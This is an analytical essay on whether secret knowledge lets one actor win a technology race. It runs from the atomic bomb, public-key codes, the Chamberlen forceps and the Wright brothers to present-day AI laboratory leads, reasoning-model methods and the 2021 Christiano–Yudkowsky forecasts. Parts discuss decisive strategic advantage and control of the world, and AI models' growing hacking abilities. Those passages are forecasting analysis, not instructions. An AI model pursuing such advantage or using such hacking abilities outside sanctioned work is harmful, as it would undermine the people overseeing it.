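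Few of the ten large jumps seem to have depended on secrets. Katja Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, explains the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, as the crossing of a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying farther for years, but they could not affect the record for the fastest ocean crossing until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liners. Anybody following aviation could have seen this coming, and a newspaper had offered a prize for the flight. By a rough sorting, concealed knowledge played a large part in three of the ten events, all of them military: nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental missile and a German gun of the First World War.

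### A base rate from a different sample

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere estimates that 24 per cent of technologies have had a big jump. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list and read up on each, usually in its Wikipedia entry. He thought 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He guessed that a third of the 12 big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would leave 8 per cent.

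AI Impacts' 32 per cent and Sempere's 24 per cent measure different things. AI Impacts' figure is the share of promising candidates that it confirmed after a close look, while Sempere's is closer to the share of all technologies that are promising candidates. One reply to his post compared the technologies that both had examined. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly having a big jump, and AI Impacts had confirmed three of those. If the same proportion held for all his big jumps, about 10 per cent of technologies would have a large, clear one. With only seven cases, however, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent.

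Sempere's sample has biases too. He warned that his interest in jumps might lead him to see too many, and Wikipedia is more likely to cover the history of a successful technology than a failed one. A broad subject such as robotics also has more places for a jump than a narrow one such as condoms, though he found big jumps in 24 per cent of each kind.

The methods gave very different results for aviation. Sempere counted it as a big jump because of the Wright brothers. AI Impacts found only one jump in flight speed between 1903 and 1976, which came in 1956 and equaled 19 years of progress at the previous rate. But its data start in 1903, the year of the Wrights' first flight, so they cannot show whether that flight was a jump.

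Neither survey measured how far ahead of its rivals one actor was. Whether progress was sudden doesn't settle this, because several firms may make a jump together and one firm may produce every point on a smooth trend. A critic of Sempere's post argued that suddenness should be judged from the perspective of the people who have to respond. European ships may have grown gradually, but the Aztecs had not been following the trend. Finding out what a secret did for its holder requires looking at particular races.

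### The atomic bomb

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium atoms in Berlin, and physicists around the world knew about it within weeks. Germany, Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Japan all started research on fission. At first nobody knew whether a bomb would be small enough to carry. In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Their estimate was far too low, but it helped persuade the British government that a bomb was practical.

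Grace notes that by the time people understood that a nuclear weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort. There was no long period in which small teams could build weak versions, though Christiano expects most technologies to go through one.

One concealed fact may have set back Germany's nuclear program. A reactor needs a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them, and pure graphite works. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish the measurement that showed this. Walther Bothe, in Germany, tested graphite that contained impurities and concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. The Germans relied on heavy water, which was scarce, and never got a reactor to work. But publication might have changed little, because another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had worked out that impurities were to blame, and the army seems to have decided that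 pure graphite would cost too much.

The American edge came largely from resources. Grace puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at around $23 billion in 2018 dollars. More than four-fifths of the money went to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which produced uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent went to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. A rival that had stolen every drawing in 1943 would still have had to build the factories. In a discussion of *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, one participant argued that people wrongly attribute the bomb's suddenness to physics alone, when learning to produce uranium and plutonium in quantity was part of the technical progress. Another replied that this kind of argument relies on measures chosen to make history look smooth.

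The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. The Soviet Union had information from spies such as Klaus Fuchs and from a general account of the project that the American government published days after Hiroshima. The Americans badly overestimated their lead. About three weeks after the Soviet test, before anyone had told its analysts about it, the Central Intelligence Agency still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet test.

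Historians dispute how much the two atomic bombs dropped on Japan hastened its surrender. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop Stalin from tightening his control of eastern Europe or blockading West Berlin in 1948. The monopoly was also weaker than it appeared, since the United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948.

Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) argued over whether the United States could have won more. One thought it could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities and replacing the bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. Another answered that the Soviet Union had kept fighting after losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it might have responded to the loss of a few cities by overrunning the rest of Europe. Grace added that even if the United States could have dominated the world this way, a small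 group within it would have found that hard to do. The second reader's objection seems strong for 1946, when the United States had so few bombs, and weaker for 1949.

### Leads between the superpowers

The four years between the American and Soviet bombs were long by the standards of the Cold War. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared when different countries acquired several strategic technologies. For the first two countries in each race, the dates are:

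| Technology | First | Second | Lead in calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 |
| Hydrogen bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 1 |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 0 |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 |
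| Missile with separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 |

The average lead is two years, and four of the six leads are a year or less. Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligent machine would finish before anyone else began the final stage. A one-year lead would be more than enough if that stage took a few weeks, but not if it took a decade.

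The dates depend on which milestone is counted. The Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, before the United States did, but the Americans put theirs into service first. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a more limited design than the American one, and the Soviet Union did not test a comparable weapon until 1955. The table also covers two rivals that both had enormous resources and spied on each other. The third country to reach a milestone usually did so much later. China, for example, became the third country to put a person in space in 2003.

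### Public-key cryptography

Unlike an atomic bomb, a new code can be developed without uranium plants. Until the 1970s, two people exchanging coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand, and armies spent a great deal on delivering keys safely. By early 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had shown that agreeing on a key beforehand was unnecessary in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards.

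Williamson's method lets two people create a shared key while an enemy listens. Suppose everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. Alice secretly chooses 6, divides 5^6 by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 8. Bob secretly chooses 15, divides 5^15 by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 19. Alice then raises 19 to the power of 6, Bob raises 8 to the power of 15, and each divides by 23. Both get a remainder of 2, which becomes their key. The enemy has intercepted only 8 and 19. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to work out the key from the messages.

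Very few people outside the intelligence agencies were working on the problem. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, devised a method in which one person sends a million coded puzzles, each hiding a different key and label. The other person solves one at random and announces its label. A listener who doesn't know which puzzle contains that label must solve about half a million on average to find the key. The method was too clumsy for practical use, but it proved that two strangers could agree on a key in public. By one account, Whitfield Diffie had been sure this was impossible, and kept working on it because he had heard that someone named Merkle disagreed. In 1976 Diffie and Martin Hellman published the method Williamson had found, and in 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, rediscovered Cocks's method.

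Ellis's general idea therefore preceded the published work by six or seven years, Cocks's method by less than four and Williamson's by about two. GCHQ kept the discoveries secret but gained little from them because it lacked a use for them. Computers were still slow and expensive, and the agency seems to have made little use of the methods before outsiders found them. It didn't patent them, and it didn't reveal that it had found them first until December 1997. The MIT group patented its version and founded a company to sell it.

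### The Chamberlen forceps

The Chamberlens, a family of Huguenot surgeons who settled in England in 1569, kept the design of their obstetric forceps secret far longer. Probably around 1600, one of them designed a pair of curved metal blades that a surgeon could slide around a baby's head one at a time and then lock together. With these forceps he could sometimes deliver a living child when labour had stopped, while other surgeons often had to kill the child to save the mother. According to tradition, the family carried the instrument in a large gilded box and blindfolded the mother before opening it.

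Hardly anyone had the chance to make the same discovery. Midwives attended most births but seldom had surgical instruments, and families usually sent for a surgeon only when they had given up hope for the child. The rewards were still easy to see, since rich families paid well for a safe delivery and the Chamberlens attended queens.

The secret was harder to sell than to use. In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen offered it in Paris for a large sum. François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician, asked him to prove its worth on a woman with a severely deformed pelvis. Chamberlen worked for about three hours and failed, the woman died, and he went home without a sale. This was an extreme form of Arrow's problem, because the buyer would not pay without proof and the seller would not show him the instrument. Chamberlen later seems to have sold something in Amsterdam, possibly only one blade.

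In about 1720 Jan Palfijn, a surgeon from Ghent, showed a simpler pair of blades to the Academy of Sciences in Paris, and English practitioners described forceps in print in the 1730s. It is unclear how much of this was independent discovery and how much came from the Chamberlen family. Either way, the secret had lasted about 120 years. A secret has an even chance of lasting that long if the combined risk of theft, leaks and rediscovery is only about 0.6 per cent a year. But historians would write about the secrets that lasted, so the Chamberlens may have faced a higher risk and been lucky. At 2 per cent a year, about one secret in 11 would survive for 120 years.

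The forceps brought the Chamberlen family money and royal patients. Their advantage came mainly from the secret, though using the blades safely also took skill. But a few men could attend only a small fraction of births. The family also tried to organise London's midwives under its own direction, but the College of Physicians opposed the plan and it failed, so the Chamberlens never turned their technical monopoly into control of their profession.

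### The Wright brothers

In 1901 Wilbur and Orville Wright tested a glider that produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated from published figures. That autumn they built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop and measured up to 200 small wings. The formula engineers used was

lift = k × area × speed² × C,

where C depends on the shape and angle of the wing and k is a constant for air pressure. Many engineers put k at 0.005. The Wrights concluded that it was about 0.0033, so anyone who used the old value would expect about 50 per cent too much lift. The tunnel gave them reliable values of C, which told them which wings to build.

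The Wright brothers shared their wind tunnel results with a few friends, including the engineer Octave Chanute, but did not publish them. They also had skills that could not be learned from tables of data. They had flown their gliders as kites and then practised gliding before they added an engine. Several other experimenters had died or crashed while learning to fly.

The Wrights' best-funded American rival was Samuel Langley, who had $50,000 from the War Department. His machine fell into the Potomac River for the second time nine days before the Wrights flew in December 1903. Few others were close to powered flight, partly because the potential reward seemed small. Many experts thought it impractical, and nobody could yet identify customers.

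The Wright brothers' first flight lasted 12 seconds. By October 1905 they could stay up for 39 minutes and cover 24 miles. They then stopped flying for two and a half years, because they wanted a buyer to sign a contract before seeing the machine. Governments hesitated to pay for something they had not seen, as Mauriceau had with the forceps.

The Wrights first flew a full circle in September 1904, and nobody in Europe did so until Henri Farman in January 1908, which gave them a lead of more than three years in controlled flight. But Farman's success shows that rivals did not need the Wrights' wind-tunnel data, because a more powerful engine could make up for an inferior wing. His engine produced about 50 horsepower, while the Wrights had first flown with about 12. When Wilbur finally flew in public in France in August 1908, the French admitted that his control was far better than theirs,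 but they could now see how he did it. Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel the following July, and by about 1911 European aeroplanes were outperforming the Wrights'.

By then the brothers depended on a patent for their edge. It covered their method of control, not the tunnel measurements. They sued their competitors and won the main American case in 1914, but Wilbur had died in 1912 and Orville sold the company in 1915. In 1917 the government, which needed aircraft for the war, pushed the industry into sharing its patents. The brothers had won the race to fly and earned a good deal of money, but they never secured a lasting monopoly. Their long silence may have hurt them more than it helped, since it gave rivals time to improve while the brothers did not.

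### A gun that shelled Paris

In March 1918, Germany began shelling Paris with a gun about 75 miles away. Parisians at first blamed an aircraft too high to see. The shells rose about 25 miles, which AI Impacts counts as 227 years ahead of the trend for altitude. Germany kept the secret unusually well. According to Grace, its army dismantled the guns before retreating and never gave the Allies a complete one, although the Treaty of Versailles required it to.

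Germany gained very little from this. The shells carried a small charge, the barrels wore out quickly, and the gunners could not aim at anything smaller than a city. The gun killed about 250 people and frightened many more, and Germany lost the war within eight months. Nothing went higher than the gun's shells until a German V-2 rocket in 1942. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. If so, Germany was the only country to have one mainly because no other country wanted one.

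### Were long-held secrets found where few people were searching?

None of the five secrets gave its holder a decisive strategic advantage, and only the forceps produced a long monopoly that depended mainly on secrecy. These cases are weak evidence about races in general, because there are only five and they were chosen for being famous or instructive. Even if secrets decided 30 per cent of races, a random sample of five would include no such case about 17 per cent of the time (0.7^5).

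The longest-held secret came from a nearly empty field, as the argument about searchers predicts. By contrast, many laboratories were testing ceramics in early 1987 as superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance when cold. Paul Chu, Maw-Kuen Wu and their colleagues found one that worked above 90 kelvin (about −183°C), a jump that AI Impacts equates to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. Their manuscript named ytterbium instead of yttrium until they corrected it just before publication. Chu said it was a typing error, but some rivals suspected a decoy. Either way, a group in Beijing announced a similar material within weeks.

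Public-key cryptography fits the pattern less well. Only a handful of people outside government were working on it, but they independently made each of GCHQ's discoveries within seven years. Computers had made both the problem and its solution easier to see, so a few researchers were enough. Several countries were working on the atomic bomb, but the cost of the factories kept the second success four years behind the first. The forceps also date from a century when medical knowledge spread slowly, which would have helped any secret last.

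The five cases are therefore consistent with secrets lasting longer in fields where few people search, but they cannot establish it. Even if crowding made no difference, the least crowded of five fields would have the longest-held secret one time in five. The record may also omit well-kept secrets from crowded fields. Public histories of public-key cryptography left out the first three people to discover it until December 1997.

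## Do AI laboratories hold secrets that could decide their race?

A company that made an important discovery in AI could hide it for years, as GCHQ hid its new codes. It is much harder to hide how good a product is once customers have it. Outsiders can therefore measure how far one company's released models are ahead of another's, even when they cannot see the discoveries behind them.

### How long anyone stays in front

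Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. GPT-4 held first place for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, OpenAI's o1 had the next longest stay, at just over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026, first place changed hands 17 times, and the median stay was about seven weeks.

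Companies stay ahead for longer than individual models do, because the model that overtakes the leader sometimes comes from the same company. Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, lists 12 changes of lead between companies from March 2023 to a record set in November 2026. After GPT-4's long run, each company's lead lasted about three months on average.

Even the order at the top is uncertain. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, but their plausible ranges overlapped (156 to 167 and 154 to 165). By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind at 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

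Then Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, so an eight-point gap is roughly six months of progress. But TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists new flagships from Google and OpenAI within nine days of Anthropic's, and a competitor's release can close such a gap.

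Followers outside the leading American companies are months behind too. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months measured the previous October. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

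In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute measured the gap in hacking skill between leading open-weight models and the frontier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). It gave models 70 short tasks and also let them attack simulated company networks. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November.

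| Followers | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, early 2026 (Edwards and Emberson) | General | 4 months |
| Chinese models since 2023 (Epoch AI) | General | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, 2025 (AISI) | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| Open-weight models, mid-2026 (AISI) | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart) | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

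The last two rows come from different tests, so they do not prove that the gap has widened again. It may have widened, because two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large jumps in April 2026, and AISI warned that its figure was not a prediction of how soon open models would match them. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers found Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, well behind the leading American models at hacking. All these lags are far shorter than the roughly three years competitors took to enter the product markets in Agarwal and Gort's study.

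### What public scores miss

Epoch AI scores only models with at least four test results, so a model that its maker keeps private is usually unranked. Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, an unreleased system from May 2026, is listed without a score.

Claude Mythos Preview is a better-documented case. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the model could find software flaws by itself. Selected partners had already been using it to find and fix flaws in their own programs, and the public could not yet use it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The timing suggests that AI found many of them, though it does not show how many were due to Mythos. The model was also improving out of public view. After its first tests, AISI received a newer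 version, which was the first to complete both of the institute's simulated attacks.

Release dates can make a laboratory's lead look smaller or larger than it is. Suppose one laboratory finishes a model in January and releases it in April, while a rival finishes an equally good one in May and releases it at once. The first laboratory appears to lead by one month but actually leads by four. If the rival had instead finished the previous December and waited until May, the rival would have been a month ahead.

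AI laboratories never release some of their strongest models to the general public. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplies it only to customers it has checked. OpenAI limits GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

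Exclusive access gives those customers a head start, but using it can also help people who don't have it. When a company repairs a flaw, attackers can learn from the repair where the flaw was. Bogaart and colleagues describe how GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each by studying repairs that had not yet reached users.

Outsiders can learn little from tests of public models about any abilities that companies use only for their own research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public models for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and concluded that the abilities useful for AI research were also becoming harder to measure. Companies could help by publishing more. thezvi, in *AI #196*, reports that in November OpenAI released figures on how much better its models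 had become at predicting text during training, and asked its competitors to do the same. If they all used the same text for this measurement, outsiders could compare their progress before it reached products.

### What a lead consists of

A laboratory can be ahead because it has more chips, better data, more skilled engineers or methods it has not published, and only some of these advantages are secrets.

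Computing power is the easiest to count. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, and that the amount added has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If America's total has grown at the same rate, it was as large as China's is now about

ln(7.2) ÷ ln(2.5) ≈ 2.2

years ago. On computing power alone, then, Chinese models should be about two years behind, not seven months. The comparison is rough, because companies use many of their chips to serve customers, and Chinese companies can rent machines abroad. But it suggests that Chinese laboratories are making up for much of the shortage in other ways.

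Individual models show the same pattern. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 calculations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Less than seven months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored slightly higher but took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train, 86 times fewer. Epoch labels the Grok figure speculative, but even if it is five times too high, Kimi K2.5 still took about 17 times fewer calculations.

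Some of that saving may have come from distilling the leaders' models. In distillation, a company trains its model on a better model's answers, so it benefits from the other company's data and methods without learning what they were. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. But distillation has limits, and The Decoder suggests it may be a reason Kimi K3 is weak at hacking. Leading models often refuse to write attacks, which could leave a copier with few examples to learn from.

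Skill can also move between companies through hiring. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and that summer the company hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on very generous terms. A year after Llama 4, it released Muse Spark, which Epoch AI scores at 155, the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out two months earlier. Meta also had an enormous supply of chips, so nobody can say how much of the recovery was due to the new staff. But if Meta had lacked know-how, hiring made up for it in less than a year.

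### Are the methods worth guarding?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI laboratories hold secrets that could decide their race. He thought that better algorithms were contributing about as much to AI progress as bigger computers, each adding roughly a threefold gain a year. On that trend, a rival cut off from two years of discoveries would need about ten times as much computing power to keep up, and one cut off for four years would need about a hundred times as much. He also expected laboratories to run short of text to train on, so that only those with new methods could keep advancing. He believed that American companies were protecting their discoveries so poorly that China could steal them.

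His argument depends on where the gains from algorithms come from. Hans Gundlach and colleagues investigated this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had reduced the computing power needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. The important improvements that Gundlach and colleagues tested in small models accounted for less than a tenfold saving, and they estimated that others described in the literature added less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of computing power.

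This makes it less important to guard every small trick and more important to guard a large one. Google's researchers published the transformer in 2017, and anyone could use it. If Google had understood its value and kept it secret, it might have had a very large advantage for as long as the secret lasted. A method like this is also most valuable to whoever has the most chips. Suppose a method cuts the computing power needed by a factor of two on a small budget, and that factor doubles with every tenfold increase in the budget. A laboratory with a thousand times the budget would then need only a sixteenth as much computing power as before, while a thief with the small budget would still need half.

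Matthias Mertens and colleagues asked the question more directly in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026). They compared several hundred models and estimated that computing power explained 80 to 90 per cent of the differences in performance at the frontier. Companies' own methods mattered more for smaller, cheaper models. Models from the same company could differ more than fortyfold in efficiency, so a company with good methods evidently did not always benefit equally from them.

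Followers may also quickly learn to do without a secret. Aaron Scher, of the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested in late 2025 that the computing power needed to match an existing model might be falling sixtyfold a year. At Aschenbrenner's threefold rate, a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to match what the leader can do today, compared with less than seven months at Scher's rate.

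Aschenbrenner could reply that fast catch-up is what he was complaining about. Scher's rate applies to a world where researchers change jobs, companies publish some of their work and rivals train on one another's products. A laboratory that prevented all this might stay ahead for longer. Gundlach's figures also end in 2023, soon after leading companies began keeping most of their methods secret, so they don't measure the value of methods hidden since then.

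### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 offers evidence of how long one method stayed hidden. Earlier chatbots usually started answering immediately, while o1 first worked through a long chain of reasoning. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries many answers and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a promising internal project called Q*, and in July 2024 that it was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. When OpenAI released o1-preview that September, it published charts showing that the model improved with more reinforcement learning and with more computing time per answer. It did not publish the training method. It also showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning, partly, it said, for competitive advantage.

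| Date | Event | Time since o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1-preview | – |
| 20 November 2024 | DeepSeek, a Chinese company, shows an early version of R1 | 10 weeks |
| 5 December 2024 | OpenAI releases the full o1 | 12 weeks |
| 19 December 2024 | Google releases a reasoning version of Gemini | 14 weeks |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes R1 and explains how it works | 19 weeks |

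R1 matched o1 at a fraction of the cost, as the technology site DropThe noted, and the method turned out to be fairly simple. DeepSeek began with an ordinary language model and gave it problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model produced a group of answers, and each answer received the score

(its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

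Training then made answers with positive scores more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so a rare success on a hard problem has a large effect. In DeepSeek's first experiment, this method alone raised the model's score on a difficult American mathematics competition from about 16 per cent to 71 per cent.

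OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on output from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying the models' reasoning but accepted that the web pages it trained on might contain some of their answers. Moonshot published a similar method on the same day as DeepSeek, which makes it more likely that a capable team could work the method out for itself, though both companies already knew from OpenAI's charts that reinforcement learning was worth trying.

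OpenAI's secret lasted a little over four months after the first product that used it, or about 14 months counting from the first report of Q*. It was still useful. When DeepSeek matched o1, it had caught up with the method but still trailed OpenAI, which had already announced a stronger successor, o3.

### When three months are worth thirty

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a lead could become much more powerful without getting any longer if progress sped up. That could matter for a lead of four months, which otherwise looks too short to decide a race for control of the world. If AI sped up progress tenfold, a laboratory three months ahead would lead its rivals by the equivalent of thirty months of ordinary progress. At the recent pace of 15 points a year, that is about 38 points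 on Epoch's index, more than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

Faster progress has already increased the capability gap that a four-month lead represents, though on a small scale. Epoch AI found that the frontier was rising by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by 15 points a year afterward. That raised the gap from less than 3 points to 5.

The effect is much stronger if progress keeps accelerating. Suppose that AI's ability doubles after 12 months, doubles again after 6, again after 3, and so on. Christiano mentioned this kind of sequence in 2021. If ability starts at 1, after t months it is

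24 ÷ (24 − t).

The table shows what happens if a follower takes exactly the same path four months later.

| Month | Leader's ability | Follower's ability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 times |
| 12 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.7 times |
| 21 | 8 | 3.4 | 2.3 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 4.4 | 3.7 times |

If ability had doubled every 12 months throughout, the leader's advantage would have stayed at about 1.3 times. The formula becomes infinite at 24 months, so real progress must slow before then, but the advantage could already be large by the time it does.

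The weak point in the argument is its assumption that the lead stays fixed. If the follower is three months behind because it still has three months of research to do, and AI makes its research ten times faster too, it will finish in about nine days. The lead then shrinks as fast as progress speeds up, so it gives the leader no more advantage than before. Kokotajlo's conclusion holds only if the follower is waiting for something AI cannot speed up, such as a new power station or a delivery of chips, or if the leader's research speeds up more than the follower's.

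The second is possible if the leader keeps its best system for its own researchers, leaving rivals with tools several months older. But the leader would then give up revenue that it may need for the next system, while selling the system would give rivals much of the same help. Faster progress could also make ordinary secrecy more valuable. If research sped up tenfold, engineers wouldn't change jobs ten times as often, so a method that stayed hidden for four months might give its owner a lead worth several years of ordinary progress.

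How much AI progress can accelerate depends on whether research speeds up faster than further advances get harder. Suppose that every doubling of AI's ability also doubles the speed of research. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the one before, a first doubling of 12 months leads to a second of 9 and a third of less than 7. If each takes three times as much work, they take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down. Waiting for experiments can also limit the speed-up. If it takes up half of researchers' time, even instant thinking would only double their pace. Christiano expected progress to be perhaps twice as fast when AI first did most of the work, which would make a three-month lead worth six months of progress at the earlier pace.

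The evidence from 2026 does not yet show a self-reinforcing acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI dates the last clear speed-up to 2024 and notes that it roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, so a new method may explain it better than AI doing its own research. Mantell and Stewart describe a test in which six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, such as drafting short research articles. The test found that AI could not yet take over the jobs. In another Epoch test, models that repeatedly played a complicated board game showed little sign of learning from experience. However, Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, and Fable 5.2 scored higher than an earlier trend had predicted. That single score could be an ordinary fluctuation, but laboratories may be using stronger systems than anyone outside has tested.

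### How the 2021 forecasts turned out

Some of the predictions that Christiano and Yudkowsky made in 2021 can now be checked, and the first could be checked within weeks. In November 2021 Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a small academic team's program that learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, or about two hours of play. DeepMind's MuZero had trained on at least 200 million frames, though it also reached a higher standard. Yudkowsky thought this might flatly contradict Christiano's view, because outsiders seemed to have suddenly overtaken a leading laboratory on a problem it cared about.

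The leap soon looked much smaller. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that the more efficient version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames to play as well. Christiano thought earlier methods had brought gains of about fourfold one year and twofold the next, so another fourfold gain was close to the trend. DeepMind published similar work within days, and the lab appeared to have put little effort into this measure before. Yudkowsky agreed that Christiano had earned a point.

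This outcome only slightly favours Christiano. If such an unexciting result had a 90 per cent chance on his view and a 70 per cent chance on Yudkowsky's, one case raises the odds in Christiano's favour by less than a third. Ten independent cases would raise them about twelvefold. A single real leap would cut them to a third of their starting value, because it would have had a 10 per cent chance on Christiano's view and a 30 per cent chance on Yudkowsky's.

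Christiano's forecast for coding assistants was less accurate. In September 2021 he guessed that the value of Codex, OpenAI's program-writing model, would quickly reach less than $10 million a year and then double every year. Doubling annually from $10 million in 2022 gives $160 million in 2026. By February 2026 Anthropic was reporting annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code alone, over fifteen times as much. Claude Code had reached $1 billion within about nine months of its first preview.

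Christiano was more accurate about how the change would unfold. Coding assistants began as weak products and improved through many versions from several companies, and no company went from a useless prototype to a dominant product overnight. Yudkowsky had said that neither five years of stagnation nor a leap within two years should surprise him much. He suggested a bet in which Christiano would take his own forecast and Yudkowsky would take "literally anything else". Yudkowsky would have won on the revenue figures, but a bet that broad is easy to win and shows little foresight.

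Christiano also expected Nvidia to lose its dominance of the market for AI chips. He thought it was selling them at about ten times their cost, that competitors would erode this markup over the coming years, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. Instead, Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of what it sells, rose from about 65 per cent in the year to January 2022 to 75 per cent in the year to January 2025. This means its prices across all products rose from about 2.9 times cost to 4 times. By the end of 2025, its shares had risen about eightfold since the forecast, and TSMC's about two and a half times.

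This counts heavily against the idea that a bigger prize soon attracts enough competitors to wear down a lead, because the prize was enormous and everybody could see it. Nvidia's edge rested largely on software that programmers had used for years, good engineering and access to TSMC's factories, and little of this was secret. Competition may still arrive late. Bogaart and colleagues report that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, doubled the computing power it shipped in a single quarter of 2026.

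The clearest test was a forecast about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils. In late 2021 Christiano gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of gold-medal performance by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold. This at least doubles the odds that Yudkowsky, rather than Christiano, was right about how fast AI would improve at mathematics. But the two companies announced their results within two days of each other, so neither had the ability to itself for long.
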